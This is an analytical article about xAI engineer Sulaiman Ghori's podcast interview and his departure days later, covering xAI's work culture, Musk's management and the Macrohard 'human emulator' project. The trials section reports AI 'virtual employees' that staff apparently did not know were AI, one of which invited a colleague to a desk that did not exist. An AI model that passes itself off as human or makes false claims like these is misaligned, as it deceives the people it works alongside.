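# Sulaiman Ghori's Relentless podcast interview about xAI and his departure days later

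## Ghori, xAI and the podcast

Sulaiman Khan Ghori is a Bay Area engineer who worked from March 2025 to January 2026 at xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. On 15 January 2026 the podcast *Relentless* released an interview of about 71 minutes in which Ghori, then still an employee, talked about how xAI builds its data centres, how its engineers work and how Musk manages them. Four days later he wrote on X that he had left the company. Neither he nor xAI is known to have given a reason, but much of the press linked his departure to the interview, and some commentators wrote that xAI had fired him.

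There is a fair amount of evidence on whether what Ghori said about xAI is accurate, but very little on why he left, which is a separate question.

### Ghori's background

Ghori's title at xAI was "member of technical staff", which indicates little about his rank because AI companies give it to engineers and researchers of widely different seniority. Most published information about his earlier life comes from one unsigned article, *xAI Engineer Departs Company Days After Viral Podcast Appearance Revealing Internal Insights* (2026), which reports that he joined in March 2025. That date fits IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job*, which puts his time at the company at under a year.

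According to the unsigned article, Ghori had founded several start-ups since 2019, including Khan Space Industries and Swiftink, a service that transcribes recorded speech and adapts to the vocabulary of a particular field. Ghori commented on *Swiftink*, the service's page on the software-launch site Product Hunt, as a user and not as its founder, so the article is the only source for the claim that he founded Swiftink.

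His interest in space is easier to confirm. Emergent Atlas' *All 1082 grantees*, an unofficial directory of Emergent Ventures grant recipients, lists him in the programme's 41st cohort, in 2025, for work on space probes that would build copies of themselves. The podcast ended with stories about things he had built when he was younger, including a 3D printer that caught fire and a rocket engine that singed his jacket during a test.

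Ghori had been a founder and had built hardware before joining xAI, and he had worked there for about ten months when he gave the interview. He could describe his own team at first hand, but some of the best-known episodes in xAI's history happened before he arrived. His account of those was secondhand, based on what colleagues had told him.

### xAI in January 2026

Musk announced xAI in July 2023, saying its aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Pastis (2023) described the launch as the latest turn in his on-and-off involvement with AI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, in 2015 and left three years later after a power struggle. According to Fortune (2024), the split became a feud in which Musk sued OpenAI early in 2024 for allegedly breaching its founding agreement, OpenAI responded by publishing redacted emails, and Musk withdrew the suit that June.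 In January 2026, OpenAI was still a principal rival of xAI, along with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

xAI's main product is Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them, which the company first released in late 2023. Since March 2025 xAI had also owned X, which means that Ghori announced his departure on his former employer's own platform. The company was still separate from Musk's rocket maker, SpaceX, when he spoke. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and Musk gave the building of data centres in orbit as the purpose of the deal.

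xAI's headcount that January is less clear. Fortune put the staff at about 100 in mid-2024. The number must have been several times higher by the time of the interview, since Ghori mentioned managers with more than 100 people reporting to them, according to one listener's notes.

Three of xAI's 12 founders, who included Musk, had left before the interview. Kyle Kosic moved to OpenAI in mid-2024, and Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025. A fourth, Greg Yang, stepped down the day after Ghori left, to focus on his health after contracting Lyme disease. Fortune (2026) reported that half of the 12 had left by 11 February. A month later, nine of the 11 founders other than Musk had gone, along with about a dozen senior engineers. Ghori therefore left early in a run of departures, most of them unrelated to the podcast.

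Four terms come up throughout the interview and the argument about it.

Colossus is xAI's supercomputer site in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company trains its models on large numbers of Nvidia processors. xAI says it built the site in 122 days. The first part came online in 2024, months before Ghori joined, so his remarks about its construction are second-hand.

Ghori's last team at xAI was Macrohard, a play on the name Microsoft, so he was speaking about his own work when he discussed it on the podcast. In March, Fortune (2026) called the project the company's "biggest AI bet" and described it as an effort to build an AI agent that can do anything a white-collar worker can do. By then, xAI had reportedly paused it after its leader, Toby Pohlen, left.

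An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, it can change a piece of code, run it, read the error message and try again. Ghori said that xAI relied on agents for some of its own engineering. As well as xAI's own models, staff had been using Anthropic's through the coding tool Cursor, but Anthropic had just cut them off, according to an internal message from the xAI co-founder Tony Wu. The technology reporter Kylie Robison published the message on 9 January, six days before the episode appeared. Wu expected productivity to fall, IBTimes UK noted, and urged staff to try other models.

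Ghori puts a dollar value on commits, which are saved changes to shared software code. Programmers make them constantly, and a single commit may alter one character or thousands of lines.

### The podcast

Ti Morse hosts *Relentless* under the tagline "Interviewing the greats." His early listings, from 2024, show numbered conversations with founders of young companies, such as Soren Monroe-Anderson of the drone maker Neros. The show kept to that pattern as it grew, and the guests on Morse's episode list for the twelve months to August 2026 are mainly people who run start-ups in drones, nuclear power, rockets, metalworking and similar trades, with some investors and writers. Bigger names appeared after Ghori, with Peter Beck of Rocket Lab and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase in March 2026 and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in July.

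Morse's *Relentless* was well established by then, with 80 episodes listed on the podcast service Castbox when Ghori's was the second newest. The show was also friendly to Musk. Two months earlier Morse had released an interview with the investor Shaun Maguire called "Why Elon Outcompetes Everyone", and in April 2026 he reused the title for a conversation with Eric Jorgenson, the author of a book about Musk. Morse's description of the Ghori episode suggests an admirer's interview rather than an investigation. In it, he promises to explain how Musk "deals w fires", how xAI built Colossus so fast and why engineers should challenge requirements.

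Nearly everyone Morse interviewed alone, other than Ghori, was a founder, an investor or an author. A founder can decide how much of his company's business to make public, but Ghori was an ordinary employee. It is not publicly known whether xAI approved the interview or even knew about it beforehand.

### The sequence of events

- **March 2025.** Ghori joins xAI.
- **15 January 2026.** *Relentless* releases "WTF is happening at xAI | Sulaiman Ghori", with a running time of 1 hour, 11 minutes and 39 seconds. Several press reports give the date as 16 January.
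- **17 January.** A listener who uses the name liamzebedee publishes a page of notes on the interview.
- **19 January.** Ghori writes on X that he has left xAI, with warm words for his team. Many reports give the date as 20 January.
- **20 January.** The earliest dated press report of the departure appears. By then the episode has more than 70,000 views on YouTube, and clips from it have drawn millions on X.
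- **Later that week.** *Business Insider* and IBTimes UK, among others, report on the interview and the departure together.

The differing dates seem to come from time zones. Anything Ghori posted after 4 p.m. on 19 January in California would be dated 20 January in London, and anything he posted after 10:30 a.m. would be dated 20 January in India. Time zones could also explain why the release is dated both 15 and 16 January, as could a later upload to YouTube than to the podcast services. Only the exact times would prove this. The unsigned article and Rude Vulture's *xAI Parts Ways With Developer After Discussing Human Simulations* both date the post to 19 January.

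Both sets of dates give a gap of four days, from the 15th to the 19th or from the 16th to the 20th. Taking one date from each set gives three days or five.

### The available evidence

The recording is the best evidence of what Ghori said and how he said it. The tone matters because the line the press repeated most, about carnival permits, led to a joke between him and the host. But the recording cannot show that his claims are true, and Ghori had reasons to present xAI favorably because he worked there and was recruiting for his team.

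Readers can check some of Ghori's claims against public records for the Memphis site, such as land agreements, building permits and environmental rulings, which don't depend on anyone's memory. These records don't cover what Musk said in meetings, so accounts from other employees are more useful there. They can show whether Ghori's experience was typical, although people who worked on different teams or left on bad terms may have experienced the company differently. Later statements by Musk and xAI show what the company was willing to confirm, but those made after February 2026 need some care because the company by then had a new owner and few of its original leaders.

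Press reports are good for dates and for who declined to comment. *Business Insider* asked xAI, Musk and Ghori about the departure and none of them replied, according to the extracts in Briefly's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer*. Articles linking the interview to the departure are much weaker evidence of why Ghori left than their number suggests, because most reports drew on the same recording and the same short post.

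Morse's episode list has the audio and a one-sentence description but no transcript. The written sources for the interview are direct quotations in the press, listeners' notes and summaries, some of them machine-written (*Insider Secrets of xAI* is labelled "Generated by AI"). The quotations are the most reliable of these, so this account uses them wherever they exist. Much of the rest comes from *Core Ideas* (liamzebedee, 2026), and remarks known only from notes or a summary are identified as such. Liamzebedee's notes are terse and heavily paraphrased, but they were written two days before Ghori's post, when nobody had a reason to search the interview for a firing offence.

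Paraphrases of the same passage can differ. According to liamzebedee's notes, Tesla cars sit idle 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The unsigned article also includes a figure of 80 per cent, but seemingly as the share of the cars that are in North America. Numbers from the interview that appear in only one summary are therefore best read as approximate.

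## What Ghori said about working at xAI and for Elon Musk

On his first day at xAI, Ghori got a laptop and a badge. Nobody gave him a formal induction or assigned him to a team, according to liamzebedee's notes on the interview, so he had to find his own work. He approached co-founder Greg Yang, and that led to Ask Grok, which lets people on X ask the chatbot questions. He tells this story about four minutes into the episode, according to timestamps that Morse posted on X and TeslaMagz reproduced.

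Ghori experienced that firsthand, as well as much of the daily work he described. He probably heard some of the stories about Musk from colleagues, but it isn't always clear which, because he often said "we" when he meant the whole company.

### Organisation

xAI had three layers by Ghori's account: engineers, then co-founders and other managers, then Musk. He thought that few layers were better because information loses detail each time a manager passes it on, an effect that liamzebedee recorded as "compression".

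A company can only stay that flat if each manager has many reports. With ten reports per manager, a company of 1,000 engineers would need 100 managers, and ten more managers between them and Musk, for a total of four layers. Removing one layer of managers would leave ten managers with 100 engineers each, and Ghori did mention managers with more than 100 reports. A manager would need about 33 hours a week to give each of 100 people 20 minutes. Ghori said that managers at xAI still wrote code, but less than before. Engineers in such a structure have to settle most questions without their managers.

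The arrangement also depended heavily on the co-founders in the middle layer. Fortune reported that most of them had left by mid-March 2026, so the structure Ghori described in January may not have lasted long.

Boundaries between teams were loose. An engineer who found a fault in another team's code could fix it and merge the fix into the shared code straight away. At many software companies, the team that owns the code has to review such a change first, which catches mistakes but can take days. liamzebedee noted a general rule that people at xAI asked for responsibility and then either delivered or left, along with the proverb "Live by the sword, die by the sword," but didn't record what happened when a quick fix broke something else.

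Ghori described his own freedom in stronger terms. *xAI Engineer Departs Company Days After Viral Podcast Appearance Revealing Internal Insights* quotes him as saying "No one tells me 'no'" and, of having a good idea, "I can usually go and implement it that same day." This seems to conflict with liamzebedee's notes, which describe a proposal getting one of two answers, "no, that's dumb" or "why isn't it done already?" He may have meant that engineers could build small things without asking anyone, while larger ideas needed someone's agreement and were accepted or rejected immediately. But the article is unsigned and gets another story from the interview wrong, so the exact wording of the first quotation may not be reliable.

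Everyone worked in the same building, so an engineer with a question could walk over to the right desk, which partly made up for a lack of written documentation. Ghori said things changed too fast for anyone to keep documents current, and that staff were trying to get Grok to write them automatically. Asking in person works well until the person who knows the answer leaves. A company that writes little down then loses much of what that engineer knew about the code.

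"Everyone's an engineer," Ghori said, including the sales team. He also said that early xAI had fewer than eight people who weren't engineers, but he must have heard that from others. As an example of how small the teams were, he cited the three people who made Grok's iPhone app, which served millions of users. A team that small can manage this because the number of users has little effect on the work of writing an app, and most of the load falls on the servers that run the model, which other teams maintain.

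### Hiring

xAI wanted "engineers, just engineers", by which Ghori meant people from any background who could solve problems. He described two things that interviewers looked for, both of which come only from liamzebedee's notes.

One quality xAI looked for in candidates was a willingness to object. Ghori said interviewers gave candidates a task with an incorrect requirement and expected them to push back on it. Candidates who followed the instructions exactly would presumably do badly, however good their code was. But the test only works on people who don't expect it, and Ghori had now described it to an audience that probably included future applicants.

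Interviewers also looked for simplicity. Ghori gave the example of a problem that can be solved in ten lines of code but for which an AI model will write 200. Both versions may run correctly, but somebody has to read, test and later change every line, so the longer one takes more work for as long as the company uses it. He said one person can get more done now that AI handles the typing, but people still have to find the ten-line answer.

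The two tests fit the way Ghori said xAI engineers worked once hired. They first removed complexity from a system, then put back only the parts that proved necessary. A wrong requirement in an interview calls for the same approach, because the best response is to remove it. Morse mentioned the idea in his one-sentence description of the episode.

Ghori praised the people this process selected. He said xAI was the first place where he had needed to work hard to keep up, and that his colleagues were also "very nice and helpful". Such praise is to be expected because he was trying to recruit, but he used similar words about his team in the post announcing his departure, when he was no longer recruiting.

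### Pace and hours

Ghori said projects at xAI had no due dates because everything was due "yesterday". He advised attempting a one-year project in one month. He reasoned that the team would miss the target and take two months, but would still finish six times faster than originally planned.

The division is correct, but the result depends on whether the one-year estimate was realistic. If it was, the team has saved ten months. If somebody had padded it and an ordinary team would have finished in six months, the real gain is threefold. And if the two-month version leaves out half of the features, the comparison is between two different projects. Ghori partly anticipated this by saying that every time estimate rests on assumptions, and that a team can at least double its speed by examining them and removing the false ones. On that view, some of the sixfold gain comes from correcting a bad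 estimate and some from working faster, and the rule doesn't separate the two.

The calculation also leaves out the effect of missed targets on other people's plans. A project that takes two months against a target of one is 100 per cent late, and anyone who planned around the target has lost a month. This hardly matters to an engineer working alone on software, but it can be expensive when suppliers or another team are waiting for the result. Ghori said that Musk revised his timelines every day as new information came in, which would reduce the damage, since people would at least hear early that a date had moved.

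Ghori accepted only physical limits and thought that most others were imaginary, especially limits on how fast software can respond. He said engineers can make anything built in the last ten years run two to eight times faster by removing overhead from the "stack", the layers of ready-made software on which a program runs. Removing overhead doubles a program's speed only if the overhead took up half of the running time, and an eightfold gain is possible only if it took up seven-eighths. Some programs are certainly that wasteful, but it is hard to believe that they all are, so Ghori's claim is best taken as a reason to measure a program before accepting that it can't go faster.

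New versions of xAI's models came daily and sometimes several times a day. liamzebedee describes these as "model iterations from pre-train", which could mean that staff repeated pre-training each time or that they kept making new versions from a model that was already pre-trained. Ghori more likely meant the second, because pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, takes weeks or months for a large model. Either is possible with very small models, though, and his own project, Macrohard, favoured small ones.

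He was less specific about working hours. He mentioned sleeping pods and bunk beds at the office, as well as tents. He also described a "war room", where a team works side by side on one urgent job. The team used it for more than four months, then outgrew it and moved to the gym. In liamzebedee's notes, the beds are for "surge nights", and the unsigned article also describes surges in which teams worked through the night. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* (2026) made sleeping at work sound more general, describing a culture of extreme intensity in which engineers sleep in pods or bunk beds.

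The narrower version is better supported, because the notes predate Ghori's departure. In that version, people slept at the office during a push to finish something and went home at other times. Still, a four-month war room suggests that a push could last a long time. Neither the notes nor the press quotations give the hours in a normal working week or indicate whether an engineer could decline to join a surge without harming their position.

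### Output

Ghori gave two figures for how much xAI's engineers got done, and the press repeated both. One concerns a single project. IBTimes UK quoted him as saying, "Right now, we're doing a big rebuild of our core production APIs," and "It's being done by one person with like 20 agents." An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. xAI's live products depend on the core production APIs, so a fault in them could affect many users at once. Companies usually give a rebuild of that kind to a team.

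Ghori said the agents were "very good" and the arrangement was working well. But the work was still in progress, and rebuilds of live systems tend to run into trouble late, when the new version has to replace the old one without interrupting users. The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much work they did. Adding agents only means running more copies of a program, but one engineer still has to divide up the task, check the results and make the pieces fit. If all 20 write code faster than that engineer can read it, the extra agents either sit idle or produce code nobody has checked. Ghori himself complained that AI models write 200 lines where ten would do, which gives the engineer even more to check.

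Some coverage confused this project with Ghori's separate story about virtual employees on xAI's organisation chart. IBTimes UK reported that the 20-agent arrangement often caused mix-ups, citing messages Ghori received asking why a virtual employee wasn't at work. eWeek also described the rebuild as an example of a team relying on virtual staff. Ghori's account of the rebuild doesn't support this, since agents that rewrite an API are programming tools and don't need to be on the chart.

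It isn't clear which models the agents ran on. If Ghori recorded the interview before Anthropic, a competitor, cut off xAI's access to its models, the rebuild may have relied on models that the engineer could no longer use when the interview came out.

Ghori's other figure was a dollar amount for each commit to the main repo, the company's central body of shared code. "We did the math," he said, and he put the result at "like I think at about $2.5 million per commit". eWeek's quotation includes the words "like", "I think" and "about", which liamzebedee's notes leave out. The notes also give a total for five commits, $12.5 million of "value added in one day".

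Neither source shows how the $2.5 million figure was calculated. The simplest possibility is that somebody at xAI divided the company's value by the number of commits in the repository. Fortune (2025) reported that investors valued xAI at more than $40 billion when it raised money in December 2024. At $2.5 million per commit, $40 billion comes to 16,000 commits. xAI expanded a great deal in the 13 months between that valuation and the episode, so the true number, if it was calculated this way, is probably higher, by 4,000 commits for every further $10 billion of value. A total of this size is plausible, since 100 engineers who each made three commits a week would make 15,000 in a year of 50 working weeks.

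He may instead have divided the revenue xAI hoped to earn by the number of commits it expected to need. This would match his advice, elsewhere in the interview, to start from a revenue target and work backwards. The $2.5 million would then be a forecast, unrelated to what the company was already worth.

Either method gives an average, which shows very little about any one commit. A company worth $100 million with 100 commits in its repository would average $1 million per commit. But one commit might have created the feature that customers pay for, one introduced a serious fault, another repaired it, and the other 97 corrected spelling or tidied the layout. Removing a spelling correction would not lower the company's value by $1 million.

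The $12.5 million figure comes from multiplying the average per commit by a day's commits, which assumes that each new commit adds the average amount. That assumption leads to absurd results. An engineer who made five commits on each of 250 working days would add about $3.1 billion in a year, and 13 such engineers would add xAI's entire December 2024 valuation.

The average also includes value that didn't come from code. Investors were paying for xAI's processors and data centres, its ties to X, and Musk's record of raising money, as well as its engineers' code. And the average changes with habits that don't affect value. If everyone at xAI began splitting each change into five smaller commits, the value per commit would fall to $500,000 while the software stayed the same. Twenty agents making commits all day would have a similar effect, so heavier use of AI could lower the figure even while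 the company was getting more done.

The $2.5 million figure does show how few people were working at a highly valued company and why a day's delay might seem expensive to them, which also makes it a good recruiting line.

### Musk as a manager

In March 2025, the month Ghori joined, Musk was running five other companies as well as DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting project. Fortune said he found time for xAI by relying on trusted lieutenants. Ghori's description is compatible with this. He said Musk goes "fire to fire", fixing the most urgent problem and then moving to the next. A manager who works like that is closely involved in a few things at a time and absent from the rest, so two engineers at the same company could form opposite impressions of how involved he is.

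In the clearest example, xAI's engineers ran into a problem with Nvidia's products, Musk called the company, and a software fix arrived the next day instead of after weeks of messages. Ghori may have seen this happen or only heard about it. There is no particular reason to doubt it, because xAI had bought around 100,000 Nvidia processors for the first stage of Colossus alone, according to TeslaMagz, and a supplier has good reason to answer a customer of that size quickly. Other managers could not easily copy this method, because the chief executive of an ordinary company could make the same call and still wait weeks.

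According to liamzebedee's notes, Musk gave feedback either on broad strategy or on fine details, such as how much computing power a task used or how long a system took to respond. He apparently left most decisions between those levels, including how to organise the work, to the engineers and their managers. He also wanted proof rather than opinion, so an engineer who disagreed with a plan had to run an experiment. This rule would be demanding in a business where experiments are slow, but xAI's staff were producing new versions of models every day and could often get an answer quickly. The rule is less useful for questions that no quick experiment can settle, such as whether customers will want a product in two years.

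Ghori said Musk would end meetings by asking "how can I help?" This is one of the few details about how Musk behaved in meetings, and it is much gentler than the answers to proposals that Ghori described. Only one layer of managers separated them, so Ghori could well have heard the question himself, though the notes include no particular meeting where he did.

Ghori also credited Musk with identifying bottlenecks years in advance by starting with a target, such as a level of revenue, and working back to the physical things it would require. To take an invented example, a company that wants a certain income from an AI service can work out how many requests it must answer each day, then how many processors and how much electricity that takes. If the electrical equipment takes two years to arrive, the company has to order it long before it has the customers to justify it. Ghori said Musk also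 kept attention on one central measure that drove the financial or physical result.

This can coexist with the company's lack of due dates, though the two seem at odds. Staff can change software in an afternoon, so scheduling it gains little, but nobody can hurry a power supply that should have been ordered a year ago.

Ghori added that Musk's estimates of how long things would take had become much more accurate with experience. This claim needs outside support more than any other part of his account, because he had been at the company for ten months. He could have compared some of Musk's recent estimates with the results, but he could not have observed the improvement over the years before that.

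#### The Cybertruck

The story that spread most widely before Ghori's departure was about an engineer named Tyler, who was working on processors that xAI had just installed. Musk told him, "you can get a Cybertruck tonight", if he got a training run going on them within 24 hours. A training run, the process of teaching a model from data, requires thousands of processors to work together without faults. Ghori said that they "were training that night" and that Tyler got the Cybertruck.

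The Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt posted a clip of this on 16 January, when Ghori still worked at xAI, and Ashraf (2026) reported it the same day in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Reportedly Gave Away A Cybertruck*. The unsigned article, published after Ghori had left, names him as the winner, which his own words rule out.

Other details are less certain. TeslaMagz listed the steps involved, from cabling the racks to adding them to the Memphis cluster, and reported that such work commonly takes days or weeks at large AI laboratories. Much of this seems to be the site's own explanation of what the job would have required, and Ghori, as quoted, doesn't say how much was already complete when Musk made the offer. Getting a run started is also easier than keeping one going for weeks. Ghori could have been present, but "we" may only mean xAI, and according to TeslaMagz he told the story as one of the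 "war stories and bets" that circulate inside the company. Neither Musk nor Tyler is known to have confirmed it.

As Ghori told it, the truck was closer to a prize than a bet, as the press called it, because Tyler had nothing to lose. It was also fairly cheap. Ashraf gave its starting price as about $79,990, or $114,990 for the most expensive version, and noted that Ghori hadn't specified which one Tyler received. xAI was installing processors by the tens of thousands. If a processor of this kind costs $2 an hour to rent, leaving 2,000 of them unused wastes $96,000 a day, so a truck that gets them running one day sooner roughly pays for itself.

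Musk's forecasts for the Cybertruck, the prize in the story about his judgement, were too optimistic. In 2019 he said that the cheapest version would cost around $40,000, about half of what Tesla was charging in January 2026, and he predicted sales of up to 500,000 a year. Ashraf estimated that Tesla sold fewer than 30,000 in 2024. Those forecasts concern a different company, and Musk made at least the price forecast well before Ghori knew him, so they don't contradict what Ghori said about Musk's recent estimates at xAI. But they help explain why listeners might want more than an employee's word.

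### The limits of Ghori's account

Ghori had been encouraging people to join his team only days before he left, according to *Engineer at Elon Musk’s xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* and IBTimes UK. The bunk beds, the war room, and the lack of documentation and formal induction may have appealed to the engineers he hoped to attract, and he had as much reason to play these details up as to play them down. They are therefore not clearly more trustworthy just because they seem unflattering.

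Ghori had also been at xAI for only ten months. That was long enough to learn how his own team worked and how the company felt to someone who was doing well there, but it left him badly placed to judge what the pace did to people over several years. People at xAI delivered or left, and those who had left were not around to give him their side. But other staff have since described the company less admiringly.

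According to Briefly's extract, neither xAI nor Musk would comment on Ghori's remarks. Musk's companies often don't answer the press, so their silence is weak evidence for or against the remarks.

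## Human emulators and idle Teslas

Ghori's team, Macrohard, was building what he called a human emulator, an AI system meant to do anything a person does at a computer by reading the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. According to Rude Vulture's *xAI Ran Secret Tests Where AI Pretended to Be Human Employees*, xAI also called it "digital Optimus", after Tesla's humanoid robot, which was meant for physical work.

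### The design and the case for speed

Many older or custom-made programs have no API, so a company that wants to automate them has to pay someone to build a connection. An emulator avoids that cost and lets customers keep their existing programs. It looks at the screen, chooses an action such as a click or a typed word, carries it out, and repeats this until the job is finished. But the model has to find each button in a picture, and it can go wrong when a redesign moves the button or an unexpected window covers it.

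xAI did not invent this approach. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer through the screen in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025. Ghori thought xAI's version would stand out for its speed.

Reports of that speed range from 1.5 to 8 times a person's. The lower figure is the minimum xAI set when it chose what kind of model to build, and the higher is Ghori's estimate for the latest versions, "8x maybe, maybe more". A job that takes a person five minutes would take three minutes and 20 seconds at the minimum speed and about 38 seconds at eight times a person's speed.

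Ghori made a commercial argument for speed. He said "no one's going to wait around 10 minutes for the computer" to do something they could have done in five, but he would happily pay for the same job in ten seconds. That example describes an ambition, since going from five minutes to ten seconds is a thirtyfold gain, nearly four times his own estimate of what the emulators could do.

Speed was also why he preferred small models to the larger ones competitors were building, which reason at length before they act. Delays add up in screen work because the model has to decide what to do at every step. Over 60 actions, a model that thinks for five seconds before each one adds five minutes, while one that needs half a second adds 30 seconds.

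But a faster model can't make other programs load faster. If one of the five minutes is spent waiting for pages to open, any emulator will need at least a minute, so it can be at most five times as fast. If somebody has to spend a minute checking the 38-second job for mistakes, the total is 98 seconds, about a third of the time it takes by hand. A small model is therefore most attractive for short, routine jobs in which errors are easy to spot. In longer jobs, one early wrong click can spoil everything after it, so a slower model that makes fewer mistakes may finish sooner.

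### The trials inside xAI

xAI tested some emulators as if they were staff. They appeared on the organisation chart, and Ghori said he had several times received a message asking why somebody who reported to him wasn't in that day. "It's an AI," he explained. "It's a virtual employee." In other cases a person asked a virtual employee for help and got an invitation to come to its desk, where there was nobody. Rude Vulture reported that xAI had not announced the experiment to its staff, which would explain why they went to look.

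The newsletter FutureParty classed the desk invitations as hallucinations, the usual term for false statements that an AI model presents as true. That seems right, because "Come to my desk" is a common reply in an office, and a model that has learned from people's messages could easily produce it even though it has no desk.

Other coverage treated the same stories as evidence of the emulators' ability. Rude Vulture called the trials a proof of concept for automating office work, and Myers, in *What Does the Future Hold After “Human Emulators” Make Millions of Workers*, wrote that they showed how easily emulators could replace people. The stories don't support this, because a short message can pass for a colleague's when nobody has reason to doubt it, and the person who went to the desk still hadn't received any help. Ghori is not quoted on how many virtual employees there were, what jobs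 they had or how often they succeeded.

Ghori was more informative about the emulators' failures. When emulators kept making the same error, his team compared the emulators' work with footage of people doing the job. The team would find "like 20 different steps" that the workers had left out of their descriptions, and the workers would apologise for forgetting to mention them. People do much of their routine work without thinking about it. A clerk asked how to enter an invoice might list the fields to fill in but leave out checking whether a colleague has already entered it. An emulator that follows the clerk's description will pay some invoices twice.

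This also slowed the work for customers. According to FutureParty, xAI was building emulators for selected business clients by watching particular employees do their jobs, and eWeek reported that much of the work was still customised by hand. The Information found the interview notable because AI start-ups rarely talk about the trouble they have building such products.

The missing steps also matter for Ghori's plans for growth. He expected the rollout to go "slowly at first and then very quickly", and said that moving from 1,000 emulators to a million was "actually not very big" once the infrastructure existed. That is reasonable if the million are copies of a few emulators that already work, but much less so if they have to do many different jobs. If a million emulators covered 10,000 kinds of job, and two people needed a week to study each kind, the study alone would take 20,000 person-weeks,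 or 400 years of one person's work at 50 weeks a year.

Emulators that could handle unfamiliar jobs would remove much of that cost, and Ghori had some evidence that they could. He said that on the day of the recording, the team had shown Musk "a few cases" of tasks the model hadn't been trained on, and that the model did them perfectly. His firsthand account is encouraging, but teams usually show the boss their best examples, and he didn't say how many other untrained tasks the team had tried.

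### One million emulators in parked cars

A million emulators need a million computers to run on. Ghori said xAI could "potentially pay owners" of Teslas to let it use the computers that Tesla installs in their cars for automated driving. The owners have already paid for the processor, and the car supplies the power, cooling and network connection. He said this was a better use of money than renting from a cloud company or buying from Nvidia.

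SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, compared two Tesla computers and found a rating equivalent to 160 watts on the housing of the newer one, Hardware 4. A million of these computers would draw up to 160 megawatts across a million homes and parking spaces, and xAI wouldn't have to supply that power at a data centre.

Ghori said North America had about 4 million Teslas, which sat idle 70 to 80 per cent of the time. By those figures, 2.8 to 3.2 million cars would be idle on average. With one emulator per car, xAI would need 31 to 36 per cent of those idle cars.

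The idle share of 70 to 80 per cent is probably too low. It implies that a car is in use for about five to seven hours a day, which is more typical of a taxi than a family car. If the real figure is 95 per cent, 3.8 million cars are idle at an average moment and xAI needs only 26 per cent of them, so the number of parked cars is unlikely to be the obstacle.

The age of the cars is a bigger problem. Tesla began fitting Hardware 4 in 2023, and many of the 4 million cars are older. SemiAnalysis put the newer computer's memory bandwidth at 224 gigabytes a second, about 3.3 times that of its predecessor, Hardware 3. Bandwidth limits speed because a model of this type has to read most of its stored numbers from memory for every token, or small piece of output, it produces. An 8-gigabyte model could produce at most 28 tokens a second on Hardware 4 and about eight on Hardware 3. If a click takes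 20 tokens to specify, producing them would take at least 0.7 seconds on Hardware 4 and roughly 2.4 on Hardware 3, plus the time needed to process the picture of the screen. An emulator in an older car might struggle to be faster than a person.

The car proposal depended on small models because Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of this memory, which is too little for a large model.

Ghori said that the idle cars were "probably charging", but few of them would be at any given moment. If a car drives 35 miles a day and its home charger takes an hour and a half to replace the energy, it is charging for about 6 per cent of the day, which gives 250,000 cars out of 4 million. xAI would have to use cars that were plugged in but already full, or run them on battery power. A 75 kilowatt-hour battery would be enough, since ten hours at 160 watts uses 1.6 kilowatt-hours, about 2 per cent of its capacity,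 but owners might not accept coming back to a car with less range.

Owners would have to agree in any case, and xAI might not have to pay them much. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, ten hours of work would add 27 cents to an owner's electricity bill. If xAI paid each owner a dollar a night, a million cars would cost it $365 million a year. That is less than the $506 million it spent with Tesla in 2025, mostly on batteries for its data centres, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026). But a dollar may not be enough for owners who worry about wear on the car or a stranger's work running in their garage, and nobody is known to have asked them.

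Because these conditions compound, a plan that seems to need only a third of the idle cars can run short. If half of the 4 million cars have the newer computer and 40 per cent of those are parked and plugged in at a given moment, 800,000 are available. If a quarter of the owners agree, 200,000 are left, a fifth of what xAI would need. All three percentages are invented, and the gap would shrink as Tesla sold more cars or if one car could run two emulators (Hardware 4 has two driving chips).

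Owners would also drive their cars away while emulators were running. If this happened once a day to every car, xAI would have to move a million unfinished jobs a day to other cars, or about 12 a second. Fast emulators would help, because interrupting a ten-second job would lose little work. Longer jobs would need their progress saved regularly outside the car, and business customers would want assurance that their payroll records weren't stored in someone's parked car. A data centre has some of these problems too, but its operator controls the machines and the building.

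### What was already public

Musk had been talking about idle Tesla computers for nearly two years. On Tesla's earnings call in April 2024, he imagined a future fleet of 100 million cars, each with about a kilowatt of computing, doing AI work while they weren't driving. He returned to the idea on the October 2025 call and said such a fleet would amount to 100 gigawatts, with power and cooling already taken care of.

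Ghori's version was much smaller than Musk's and relied on cars already on the road. A million cars at 160 watts come to 0.16 gigawatts, about a six-hundredth of Musk's figure. Ghori also gave a use for the cars, running Macrohard's emulators, and a target number, details that appear to have been new. After he left xAI, Rude Vulture noted that the company had not confirmed the proposal.

Musk had already announced Macrohard on X in August 2025 as an attempt to build a software company run entirely by AI. He reasoned that AI could simulate a company like Microsoft because such a company makes mostly software. Ghori told the public how the team was trying to do it.

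xAI's managers also used the term "human emulator" in February, at a company meeting whose recording became public.

### Macrohard after January 2026

At that meeting Musk presented a reorganisation of xAI into four main areas: the main Grok model and voice, coding, images and video, and Macrohard. In the transcript, published as *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), Musk said Macrohard would probably become the company's most important project over time. He wanted it to emulate whole companies whose output is digital, and said this was why its name was painted on the roof of the training cluster.

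Toby Pohlen, who led the project, like Ghori described the product as an emulator that could do anything a person can do on a computer. He said this included using advanced engineering and medical tools, and he looked forward to rocket engines designed entirely by AI. But he called computer use one of the last areas where "AI is significantly worse than humans". This is more sober than Ghori's remarks about eightfold speed and perfect results on untrained tasks, although both could be true if the emulators were fast and did well on some tasks but were unreliable overall.

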